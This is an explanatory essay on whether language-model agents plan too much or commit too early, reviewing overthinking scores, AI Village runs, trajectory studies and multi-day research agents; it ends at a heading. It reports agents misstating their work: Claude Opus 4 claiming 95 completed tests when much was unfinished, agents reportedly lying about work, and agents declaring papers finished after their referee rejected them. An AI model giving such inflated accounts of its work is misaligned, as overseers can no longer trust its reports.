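# Do language-model agents plan too much or too little on open-ended goals?

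## What planning means for an agent, and when it is too much or too little

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Companies and researchers use agents to fix software bugs, search the web, operate computers and run machine-learning experiments. A run can last from minutes to days. During a run, the agent divides its effort between planning, which is any work that goes into choosing later actions, and carrying out the actions it has chosen. More planning can lead to better choices, but it uses time and money that could have gone into carrying them out.

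Researchers disagree about whether agents plan too much or too little. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models working on software bugs often reason at length about what might happen, when they should instead act and look at the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reported that agents given six days for a research project dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

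These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things. Cuadron and colleagues looked for reasoning that took the place of action, while Kirgis and colleagues looked at how long agents kept trying alternatives before picking one. The papers are also eighteen months apart and concern different models.

### Agents, trajectories and budgets

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. In the simplest loop, the scaffold sends the model a prompt, executes the action the model writes, feeds back the result and repeats. Many engineers call this software a harness. Some writers use "scaffold" for the parts engineers assemble beforehand, such as the instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that runs them. According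 to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), this distinction fails in practice because a harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words as synonyms and cautions that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and its scaffold together.

A trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's actions, the environment's responses, and the model's reasoning where it is visible, which it often isn't. Before it replies or acts, a reasoning model produces reasoning tokens, text in which it breaks down the problem and considers approaches. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, it usually produces between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. Developers pay for the tokens, which also take up space in the context window, the text a model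 can take into account at once. But OpenAI shows developers only the token count and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. An outside evaluator therefore knows how much the agent reasoned but has to infer from its actions what the reasoning was for. Cuadron and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's o1 models and relied on observable behaviour instead.

A budget is the limit on tokens, money, computing or clock time available to a run. A run can use up one of these long before another. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent exhausted its allowance for model usage in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of clock time left. It therefore still had time to reconsider, but no model usage left with which to do so.

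An open-ended goal doesn't specify a method or a clear point at which the work is finished. "Write a paper on this question that a top conference would accept" is open-ended, while "make this failing test pass" is closed. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) defines open-ended environments more strictly, as having no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective, which would exclude a research project with a deadline. The looser definition is enough for studying planning, because the agent must still decide for itself when it has considered enough alternatives. Cuadron and colleagues studied bug fixing with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automatic tests that check whether a fix works. Those goals are closed, so the results are limited evidence about open-ended ones. An agent that dithers over a bug fix might behave differently when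 nobody has defined success in advance.

### Three kinds of work that people call planning

Planning covers private reasoning, written plans and exploration. Private reasoning happens inside the model before it acts. A written plan is a list of steps or subgoals kept in the agent's context or in a file to guide later actions. Exploration means taking actions to learn which strategy is better, such as running a small experiment with each of three methods before choosing one.

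An agent can write a complete plan and then do little of the exploration it calls for. In one project, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent research the personas that language models adopt. The agent scheduled 42 hours of open-ended exploration and listed three methods to evaluate. It tried the first method, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours.

More private reasoning also doesn't always lead to better exploration. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in mazes with switches. Kimi and Qwen used more than 20 times as many output tokens per newly discovered tile as Claude did, and they covered more of the maze, but they solved one episode each, while Claude solved four. These numbers are small, but the paper's explanation is plausible: the agents needed to learn what a switch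 does, and they couldn't learn that by reasoning or walking more if they never flipped one. Claude also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens) than after a move that made progress (579 tokens), even though it had the most reason to reconsider when nothing changed.

The amount of reasoning alone is a poor guide to whether an agent reasons too much. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test built on interactive CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), the strongest of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32 percent of the time. Across the ten models, those that thought more tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.75). But raising a given model's reasoning effort helped in some cases, so the correlation doesn't show that more thinking caused the failures. Weaker models may need more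 tokens to make progress. The better models thought much longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker models thought almost equally long on both.

Agents often do not follow written plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 trajectories of coding agents, most of which included instructions to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Such a plan is only advisory, because the model reasons at each step from whatever is in its context and nothing in the scaffold forces it to follow the plan. Some models kept closely to the four phases, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Even so, the standard plan improved results, while a bad plan gave worse results than no plan.

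The plans in that study came from the scaffold's designers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had the models write their own plans, gave each plan to an ordinary step-by-step agent running the same model, and checked whether the declared steps appeared in the trajectory in the declared order. They did in 12 to 25 percent of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model, and in 42 to 68 percent on a set of web-browsing tasks. On simulated household tasks, agents kept to plans of four or five steps 37 to 50 percent of the time, but to plans of six or seven steps only 5 to 21 percent of the time. A long plan at the start of a trajectory is therefore weak evidence that planning shaped what came after it. Dropping a step is not always a fault, though, since an agent that meets something unexpected should change its plan.

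### Early commitment, early stopping and poor execution

Over-planning is continuing to plan after the improvement in the result no longer justifies the effort. Early commitment is the opposite error of settling on a strategy when further planning would still have been worth the effort. The time an agent spends planning is therefore not enough to show whether it made either error. An agent that picks a strategy in the first minute has made no mistake if the strategy is good, or if finding a better one would have taken more effort than the improvement justified.

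Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, draw the same line, reserving "premature commitment" for cases in which settling early rules out a useful revision. Their experiment illustrates why this qualification is needed. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required research, and measured how similar the model's internal states were across runs at the fourth step. High similarity went with steadier behaviour later, which suggests that the agent had settled. But similarity did not indicate whether the agent was on the right track, since it was about as high on the 21 questions that the agent kept getting wrong in the same way (0.93) as on the 62 that it mostly got right (0.90).

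We can call a commitment premature only if we know what the alternatives were worth, and some experiments are designed to make that known. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between a better and a worse partner for 50 rounds. They settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one to the end. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared models with simple search rules on the same tasks, and the models often did significantly worse.

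Early stopping, in which an agent ends the run while useful work and budget remain, is a separate failure from settling on a strategy too soon. An agent can commit to a strategy in the first hour and still work until the deadline, or explore patiently and quit halfway. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied both settled early and stopped early. They left more than half of their model-usage budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the draft again. The two failures need different remedies, because a scaffold that restarts the agent whenever it quits will deal with early stopping, but the agent may go straight back to the same poor strategy. Sometimes the scaffold causes the early stop. OpenAI warns developers that if their software drops the label that marks a message as interim commentary,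 an agent's opening remark can be mistaken for its final answer.

Cuadron and colleagues count one kind of early stopping as overthinking. They use the term "premature disengagement" for when an agent ends a task because it has predicted the outcome internally, without checking it. This fits their definition of overthinking as excessive reliance on internal reasoning at the expense of outside feedback, but it means that a run can rate high on overthinking because the agent gave up too soon. Their definition also doesn't include whether the benefits of reasoning outweigh its drawbacks, so overthinking in their sense overlaps with over-planning but is not the same thing.

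Poor execution is a different problem, in which the agent chooses a sound strategy but carries it out badly. Oota and colleagues separated execution from the choice of strategy by running every style of planning on every task, which showed how well each style could do whether or not the model would have picked it. On the household tasks, success rose from 48 to 92 percent when software built for a particular style of planning replaced the generic agent. That gain may not all come from following plans more faithfully, because the style that did best there tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt. Still, anyone who saw only the 48 percent might have blamed the agent's choice of plan. The research agents had the reverse problem. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers without help on the engineering, but the original researchers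 rejected the papers, mainly because of the choice of data and experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

An agent that commits to an approach early may still succeed if it can backtrack, that is, give up the approach and return to an earlier choice. Kirgis and colleagues saw many small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment after criticism, but neither of their two main agents ever abandoned its approach and started again.

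### When a new plan is worth its cost

Judging whether an agent plans too much or too little requires a standard for how much planning is enough. The usual standard comes from rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. It treats thinking as an action like any other, to be taken when its expected value is high enough. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a version in which another unit of deliberation is worthwhile when its expected gain outweighs the resources it uses. The agent has to make this judgement before it knows the outcome, so worthwhile thinking can still end in failure.

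Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, adapted the idea to language-model agents. Their agent carries a plan from step to step and decides at each step whether to write a new one. It should do so only when the planning advantage exceeds the cost of planning:

$$A_{plan}(c_t) > C_{plan}$$

The planning advantage is the expected gain in value from a new plan over the current one:

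$$A_{plan}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t \sim \psi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t,\, d_t = 1)}\left[V(c_t, p_t)\right] - V(c_t, p_{t-1})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the current step, and $c_t$ is the agent's context at that step: the latest observation, the history so far and any existing plan.
- $p_{t-1}$ is the plan the agent already has, and $p_t$ is the new plan it would write.
- $d_t = 1$ means that the agent decides to write a new plan. If $d_t = 0$, it keeps the old one.
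- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set.
- $\psi_\theta$ is the planning policy, the model's way of writing plans in a given context. $\pi_\theta$ is the acting policy, its way of choosing actions once it has a plan.
- $V(c_t, p)$ is the total future reward to expect if the agent goes on from here with plan $p$ and chooses its actions by $\pi_\theta$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the new plans the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each.

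The average in the formula is over the plans this model would write, so a poor planner gains little by planning, however good the best possible plan is. $V$ also depends on what the agent actually does. If it ignores its plans, as the coding agents often did, the two values in the formula are nearly equal, so the advantage of a new plan is close to zero.

The cost has three parts:

$$C_{plan} = C_{tokens} + C_{latency} + C_{noise}$$

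$C_{tokens}$ is the cost of generating the plan and is proportional to the plan's length. $C_{latency}$ is the cost of the delay while the agent plans. Paglieri and colleagues could set it to about zero because their test games wait for the agent to move, but it may be the largest of the three for an agent with a deadline. $C_{noise}$ is the cost of instability, since an agent that keeps replanning may swing between subgoals and retrace its steps. It equals $k_{noise} \cdot f_p \cdot (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$, where $k_{noise}$ is a constant, $f_p$ is how often the agent replans and $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans. Under this formula, frequent replanning does the most harm when the plans are bad.

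The advantage of a new plan also changes during a run, because old plans become outdated, an effect the researchers call plan drift. Detailed plans become outdated faster than general ones, and any plan does so faster in an environment that changes unpredictably. Replanning therefore becomes more useful over time, with a sharp increase after a surprise.

No agent explicitly calculates this sum. Paglieri and colleagues used it as a guide for training, and in their experiments planning at intervals generally beat planning at every step. An observer cannot calculate it from a trajectory either, because a trajectory does not show what would have happened under the plan the agent did not choose.

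### An example with three approaches

Suppose an agent can choose among three approaches to a job. Two yield 1 unit of output an hour and one yields 3. The agent knows this but not which approach is which, and it cannot tell from doing the work. It can find out by testing all three, which takes 15 hours and produces no output.

If the agent picks an approach at random and stays with it, it can expect (1 + 1 + 3)/3 units an hour, or about 1.67. If it tests first, it gets 3 units an hour for the time left after the 15 hours.

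| Hours available | Choosing at random (average) | Testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 33.75 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 100 | 167 | 255 |

With $T$ hours available, testing gives a higher expected output when $3(T - 15) > 5T/3$, which means when $T$ is above 33.75 hours. Testing gives up 25 units, the output the agent could have expected from 15 hours of work on a random choice. The agent then gains 1.33 units for every hour that remains, so it needs 18.75 hours after the test to make up the loss. Testing for 15 hours is therefore over-planning in a 30-hour job, while skipping the test is early commitment in a 100-hour job. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) makes the general point that when an agent uses resources to open up a better option, the benefit builds up over the time that remains.

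The remaining time also matters within a single run. An agent that picked at random at the start of a 100-hour job would still benefit from stopping to test at hour 50. After hour 66.25, it has less than 33.75 hours left and should keep its original choice. It would therefore be right not to reconsider at hour 80, even though picking at random was a mistake.

A single result also doesn't show whether the decision was sound. In 100 hours, the agent that chooses at random ends up with 100 units two times in three. The other third of the time it gets lucky and ends up with 300, which beats the careful agent's 255.

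An agent can also be right to plan and still plan too much. Suppose each approach takes 5 hours to test. After two tests, the agent can work out the third rate by elimination, so it would learn nothing from a third test. If it stopped after two, it would have 90 hours left for work and produce 270 units.

Finally, the answer depends on what the agent knows beforehand. If its hunch about the best approach is right 80 percent of the time, acting on the hunch yields 2.6 units an hour on average, or 260 units in 100 hours. That is slightly more than testing yields in the same time, and testing would yield more only in jobs longer than 112.5 hours. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, found something similar in agents that had to reach a coin through rooms with unknown connections. Some agents guessed the layout and planned the whole route,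 while others planned only as far as they could see. Both kinds solved about as many problems. When the agents that guessed had reliable statistics about the layout, they needed around 40 percent fewer calls to the model than the others. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and made far more failed moves.

The models in that experiment also treated the statistics almost as facts, which did little harm because all the statistics were accurate. In the three-approach job, an agent that mistakes a blind guess for knowledge will skip the test no matter how long the job is, and over 100 hours it loses 88 units on average as a result.

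## Signs that an agent plans instead of acting

The calculation for the three-approach job used numbers that nobody watching a real run would have. Researchers looking for over-planning in trajectories have to rely on visible signs instead, such as long reasoning that ends without an action, or documents about a job the agent never starts. In February 2025, Cuadron and colleagues created a score based on signs of this kind.

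### How the overthinking score works

"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified using OpenHands, an open-source scaffold in which a model can edit files and run commands. Some were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, while others, such as GPT-4o, had no special training for long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the tested models, also judged each trajectory, giving it an overthinking score from 0 to 10, where 8 or more meant that the agent relied completely on its own reasoning. The judge did not see whether the fix had worked. Its instructions avoided the word "overthinking" so that it would apply the researchers' definition instead of its own. The results section reports 3,908 trajectories, but the abstract reports 4,018.

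The judge looked for three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning future steps and makes little progress on the current one. In rogue actions, it writes several dependent actions in one message, usually after a setback, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In premature disengagement, the early quitting described above, it may stop because it is confident in its fix or because it concludes that it can't solve the problem.

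To check the judge model, four expert annotators scored 20 randomly chosen trajectories (about one in 200) by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. This agreement is some evidence that people who apply the same definition give similar scores, but it can't show that the definition identifies agents that plan too much.

The worked examples in the judge's instructions give reason to doubt that the score measures too much planning. An agent that applies the same failed fix three times in a row scores 0, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good", because it waits for a response each time. An agent that announces a fix and finishes without applying it scores 10. Both agents have arguably thought too little. The Decoder's *Language models can overthink and get stuck in endless thought loops*, a news report on the study, linked rogue actions and premature disengagement to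 the "underthinking" that another team had found in reasoning models. So only analysis paralysis is clearly a pattern of too much planning, and the score combines it with the other two.

The rule about rogue actions is also out of date. The judge's instructions allow only one action per turn, while Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes current Claude models as reading several files at once and offers a prompt to make them do so more often. Anthropic recommends this only for actions that don't depend on each other, but a judge that followed the 2025 instructions literally would still penalize it. *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, still uses the instructions, reprinting the same three patterns as its prompt for scoring overthinking.

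### Weaker models score higher

Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5 and the other models 2.2. Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' average as nearly three times higher, but it is about 1.6 times the other. They also fitted a line for each group relating the score to the share of issues resolved. With each extra point, that share was 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 points lower among the others. Both lines fit very closely, accounting for 89% of the variation among reasoning models and 84% among the others (the R² values).

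But the comparison is across models, which also differ in other ways, above all in how well they program. Cuadron and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, both at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both families, smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores, but small models are also usually worse at fixing bugs. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to understand the environment, fail repeatedly, and then fall back on their own reasoning. If so, a lack of ability causes both the high scores and the failures, and telling the models to reason less would not help much.

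Two closer comparisons in the same paper weaken the claim that reasoning models are more prone to overthinking. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28 for overthinking, and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 2.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. A gap did appear among smaller models, where those trained on R1's output averaged 6.7 and the plain Qwen models averaged 5.0. Reasoning training may therefore increase overthinking only in models too small to use it well.

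### The same model under different settings

The results for o1 are more informative because they compare the same model under different settings. Cuadron and colleagues ran it at two levels of reasoning effort, which changes how many reasoning tokens the model uses. They also ran it with native function calling, in which the model requests tools in a structured format it was trained to produce. Without this, the model writes its actions as text, which the scaffold has to interpret.

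| Setting for o1 | Mean overthinking score | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 2.77 | 21.0% |
| High effort | 2.43 | 29.1% |
| High effort, native function calling | 1.05 | 47.7% |

High reasoning effort lowered the overthinking score and raised the success rate, the opposite of what we would expect if too much reasoning were the problem. The text gives the difference in scores as 35 percent, but the means give about 14 percent. This difference can't explain much of the improvement. By the slope for reasoning models, a drop of 0.35 points on the score corresponds to fewer than 3 extra percentage points of resolved issues, and o1 gained 8.1. The most likely explanation for the rest is that more reasoning produced better fixes. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that more reasoning tokens can curb overthinking. That makes sense if "overthinking" means neglecting feedback, but then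 the score can't be used to measure how much an agent thinks.

Native function calling made a much larger difference. With the same model and effort level, the overthinking score fell by more than half and the success rate rose by 18.6 points. Some of what the judge recorded as overthinking therefore came from the interface. A model that writes its actions as text can put several in one message, or phrase one in a way the scaffold doesn't recognise, and both may look like planning without acting. Cuadron and colleagues doubted that the interface explained the whole jump, because o1 improved only from 36 to 41 percent on a separate test of function calling over several turns. Still, anyone who sees an agent write plans that never turn into actions should first check whether the scaffold is reading its actions correctly.

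### Choosing between two cheap runs

The most useful result in the paper is a way to choose among several attempts. The researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which resolved 27.3 percent of issues for $800. Choosing among three attempts resolved 30.3 percent for $1,200, compared with 29.1 percent for $1,400 from a single high-effort run. These costs are exact multiples of the $400 for one low-effort run, so they appear to leave out the cost of having a judge read every trajectory.

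A single low-effort run resolved 21.0 percent of issues, so using the score to choose between two runs added 6.3 points. This gain shows that the score can be used to identify worse attempts, because both runs were by the same model on the same issue, and neither the model's ability nor the issue's difficulty can explain the difference.

Choosing runs by the judge's score may raise the success rate mainly by filtering out agents that quit. Suppose that 30 percent of low-effort runs ended without a usable fix. The other 70 percent would need a 30 percent success rate to produce the overall rate of 21 percent. Suppose also that the judge could recognise only the runs that quit, and chose at random among the others. With two independent attempts, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one didn't quit, and 91 percent of 30 percent is 27.3 percent, exactly the reported figure. With three attempts,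 the same calculation gives 29.2 percent, close to the reported 30.3. A filter that detected only quitting could therefore have produced nearly all of the gain. The 30 percent is an assumption that the average scores can't confirm, but the researchers published the judge's written reason for every score, so someone could check it by counting the runs that quit.

### Agents that wrote about the work

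Over-planning should be easier to find on open-ended goals than in bug fixing. The best-known case comes from the AI Village, a project run by a group called AI Digest, in which agents built on models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. AI Digest gives the agents a new open-ended goal every few weeks. On 18 July 2025, it asked them to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and test themselves on it.

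According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, the agents formed sub-committees and wrote task descriptions, scoring rubrics and category schemes. Three of them independently produced nearly identical frameworks. This went on until day 118 of the project, when an organiser told them, "you've almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs", and asked them to start doing things. The page describes the writing as lasting two weeks, but its dates show ten days. The agents ran for three hours a day, so the writing took at most 30 of the 79 hours they spent on the goal.

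A language model wrote that account, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes, but the organisers' own writing broadly supports it. In the opening message reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), an organiser asked the agents to pick something that didn't involve documents or spreadsheets, because they had been making so many. AI Village's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes o3 and GPT-5 as notorious for working on spreadsheets for weeks instead of pursuing their assigned goals.

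The organiser's reminder got Claude Opus 4 to move on from designing benchmark tests, but it did not get the agent to finish them. *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, a post by Binksmith, one of the organisers, reports that Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 tests but had often done only a small part of the work, such as writing a podcast script without recording it. The machine-written account, which describes Opus 4 racing through more than 50 tests after the reminder, is less reliable about this stage.

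Not all of this was over-planning, because the goal asked for a benchmark and some of the documents were part of that job. But the agents put off running any tests for ten days, when even one early test would have shown them which tasks were feasible. Their poor computer skills also contributed to the delay. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing buttons and reporting its own misclicks as software bugs, and o3 spent days scrolling through the version history of a spreadsheet. The agents may have kept writing because it was the part of the job they could do, in which case telling them to plan less would only have exposed their trouble with computers sooner.

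Time spent on documents can be a misleading sign of planning. After a short break, GPT-5's goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week. It chose Minesweeper within a minute and played it all week without coming close to a win. It also spent a day and a half of the five days making a scoresheet and trying to share it. Someone who counted those hours would conclude that GPT-5 planned too much, but it had barely considered which game to play. The scoresheet doesn't count as planning here because it didn't help GPT-5 choose its later actions.

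In the same week, o3 searched almost continuously for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Binksmith attributes this partly to old to-do items that o3 had left in its memory when the goal changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games, usually leaving a game because it had misused the controls and decided that the game was broken. Switching this often can look like thorough exploration, so an observer also has to know why an agent switched to tell whether it is exploring.

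Newer agents were less prone to planning instead of acting. By the end of 2025, observers of AI Village had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon a goal for spreadsheets, as o3 had. Claude Opus 4.5 worked faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completing 15 chess matches to its 8 in one tournament and 18 museum exhibits to its 8 in another project. The newer agents also stayed on task longer, though they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. But AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), a machine-written account of a week in December, describes the agents again starting by documenting supposed bugs, then building tools after a reminder.

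By February 2026 the organisers were worried about inactivity instead. Their opening message in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep taking actions. According to the machine-written account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dozens of essays, and a handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. The agents also built a searchable timeline of the project with 487 events. They had chosen these goals themselves, so the essays are not evidence that they failed to act.

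None of this shows how often agents over-plan. The organisers call the events "existence proofs", and they run only one copy of each model, with a memory that carries over from goal to goal. The agents also influence one another. When the organisers repeated the games goal without shared messages, the agents stayed with whatever game they had found first. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, but they share one environment, so the project is still not a controlled experiment.

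### What newer trajectory studies measure

Some researchers now use fixed rules in place of a judge's overall impression. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, using three scaffolds. One of its rules detects search loops, in which an agent makes at least ten searches or file reads in a row without editing or trying to test anything. Such a loop is a plausible sign of too much preparation, but the 2025 judge would probably have scored it as healthy, since an agent that reads files is interacting with its environment.

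Search loops appeared in 56.1 percent of failed runs and 41.1 percent of successful ones. They also appeared in 67.6 percent of runs on hard tasks and 34.2 percent on easy ones, so Shu and colleagues warn that the gap between failure and success may partly reflect difficulty. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that if difficulty alone determined how often agents looped, the mix of easy, medium and hard tasks in each group would produce loops in about 50 percent of failed runs and 43 percent of successful ones. Difficulty, measured this coarsely, accounts for around 6 of the 15 percentage points. The other 9 could arise because looping makes failure more likely, because hard tasks vary in difficulty, or because certain combinations of model and scaffold both loop more and fail more.

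The same data contain a sign of too little planning. In 13.3 percent of failed runs, the agent made at least five edits without first using a planning tool, compared with 9.1 percent of successful runs. Both signs become more frequent as tasks get harder, so their correlation with failure doesn't show which error caused the failures. A team that looked only for too much planning, or only for too little, would find evidence for it.

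In everyday use, agents seem to get stuck fairly rarely. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify what went wrong in about 42,900 coding sessions at Meta. It found loops in 5.2 percent of sessions and failures to follow instructions in 16 percent. "Loops" included repeating the same action three or more times, editing the same file over and over, and reasoning at length without getting closer to a solution. Only the last of these resembles over-planning, so its share must have been smaller, although the team chose a classifier that avoids false alarms and so may have missed some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 got into loops more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.6 against 2.2 percent), even though it followed instructions better.

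Nanda and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model watched the run and added a short correction to the agent's context when it detected a problem. Among sessions that received one such correction for a reasoning problem, 94 percent recovered, as rated by another model. That figure overstates the method's success because it excludes sessions that needed several corrections. Still, the result fits what happened in the AI Village, where a single message ended ten days of writing. In both cases the agents were able to take the next step but needed a signal to do it.

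The length of a run is a weaker sign than any of these. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an earlier study of coding agents in which failed runs were 12 to 82 percent longer than successful ones, but those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the cause is unclear. A long run can also come from an agent that had no plan. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Nemotron-3 550B had a median run of 108 turns without the scaffold's planning feature and 74 with it, largely because the agent did less checking after its edits when the feature was on. For the weakest model, switching the feature off had the opposite effect, cutting the median run from 40 turns to 5, and most of its runs then ended without any edits.

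### What developers report about current models

*GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents develop games, could draw only on visible messages, tool calls, edits and summaries of the models' reasoning. The companies that make the models can see more, and their advice to customers describes problems common enough to need a fix.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a prompt to keep the model from "overplanning" when a task is ambiguous. The prompt instructs the model to act once it has enough information and not to work out established facts again. According to the guide, at higher effort the model can gather context and deliberate for longer than a routine task requires. The guide also describes rare cases in which the same model stops early. Late in a long session, it announces that it will now run something, then ends its turn without running it.

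An announcement like that may have little to do with planning, even though it takes the place of an action. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same behaviour in the next version and recommends a longer prompt to prevent it. Much of the prompt's effect comes from its opening, which tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. This suggests that the model had stopped to let someone approve the next step. Stopping for approval is polite in a conversation, but it wastes the remaining time in an unattended run.

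OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly suggests telling GPT-6 Astra, which is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, not to stop at proposing a plan. On small coding tasks, the model also tends to run broader tests than the change requires. This takes extra time, but it is excessive checking rather than over-planning because the agent has already chosen and made its change. Customers also have the opposite complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some agents seem to be getting lazy and even lying about their work. Neither company says how often these behaviours occur, so the guides show that over-planning persists in current models, but not whether it is more common than stopping short.

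The usual remedy is to lower the effort setting, but on current Claude models this changes more than planning. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort also controls how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before reporting back. An agent at low effort may therefore explore less and deliberate less, so if its results get worse, it is unclear which reduction was responsible.

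According to Anthropic's general guide, Claude Opus 4.6 explores more before it starts than earlier models did, and this often improves the result. For users who find the exploration excessive, Anthropic's other remedy is to tell the model to "choose an approach and commit to it" and to reconsider only if new information directly contradicts its reasoning. That is reasonable advice for a bug fix, where a failing test will expose a bad choice. But on an open-ended goal, a mediocre approach can keep producing acceptable results, and an agent that followed this instruction would have no reason to look for a better one.

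## Early commitment in research projects lasting several days

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents settle early on mediocre approaches in research projects, even though nobody had told them to. Their study, published in August 2026, used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet and has to write its own paper on it. The people who wrote the original then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, so we know roughly when each agent committed to an approach as well as how good its paper was.

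### The two questions and the grades

The first question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can split a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm for this that would ignore harmless changes and work without access to the correct answers.

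Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 for model use and a smaller sum for renting GPUs for experiments, and it could check its spending and the time whenever it wanted. It could also start subagents, separate model sessions that take on part of the work. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper. The original deadline was 120 hours. Each agent reported that it had finished, although its own referee had rejected its paper. The researchers then gave both agents another 24 hours.

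David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, gave it 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents had reasonable ideas at the start, so the papers' problems came from what the agents did with those ideas.

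### One method tested out of three

The personas agent scheduled 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, having tried one of its three methods. It had planned to show that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviours outside the training. The agent found no such effect in an early test and dropped the claim. It then repeated its experiments on the negative finding with several sizes of Qwen model and with Llama 3.

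The agent thus accepted a method because of some basic positive results and rejected a claim because of a null result, both on thin evidence. Africa's review gives a reason to distrust the null result. The agent had tried to produce reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training), which are hard to produce even with good data. Africa thought it failed largely because its datasets were small and mostly hand-written.

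After the referee's first rejection, the agent ran stronger experiments, including a comparison with a rival steering method given the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim. The 42 hours were meant for tests like this, but the agent ran it only after writing the paper. In the extra day, it tried one new method, which failed decisively in a nine-hour test on three GPUs. This is a partial exception to the finding that neither agent fundamentally changed its approach, but it came after the agent had reported that the work was complete.

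The agent left two of the three methods untested even though it had plenty of time and finished with $1,870 of its model budget unspent, which suggests that it committed early. The gap between 5 hours and 42 is weaker evidence, because agents read and write code much faster than people and this one may have drawn up a schedule that would suit a person.

### Six approaches rejected in 14 hours

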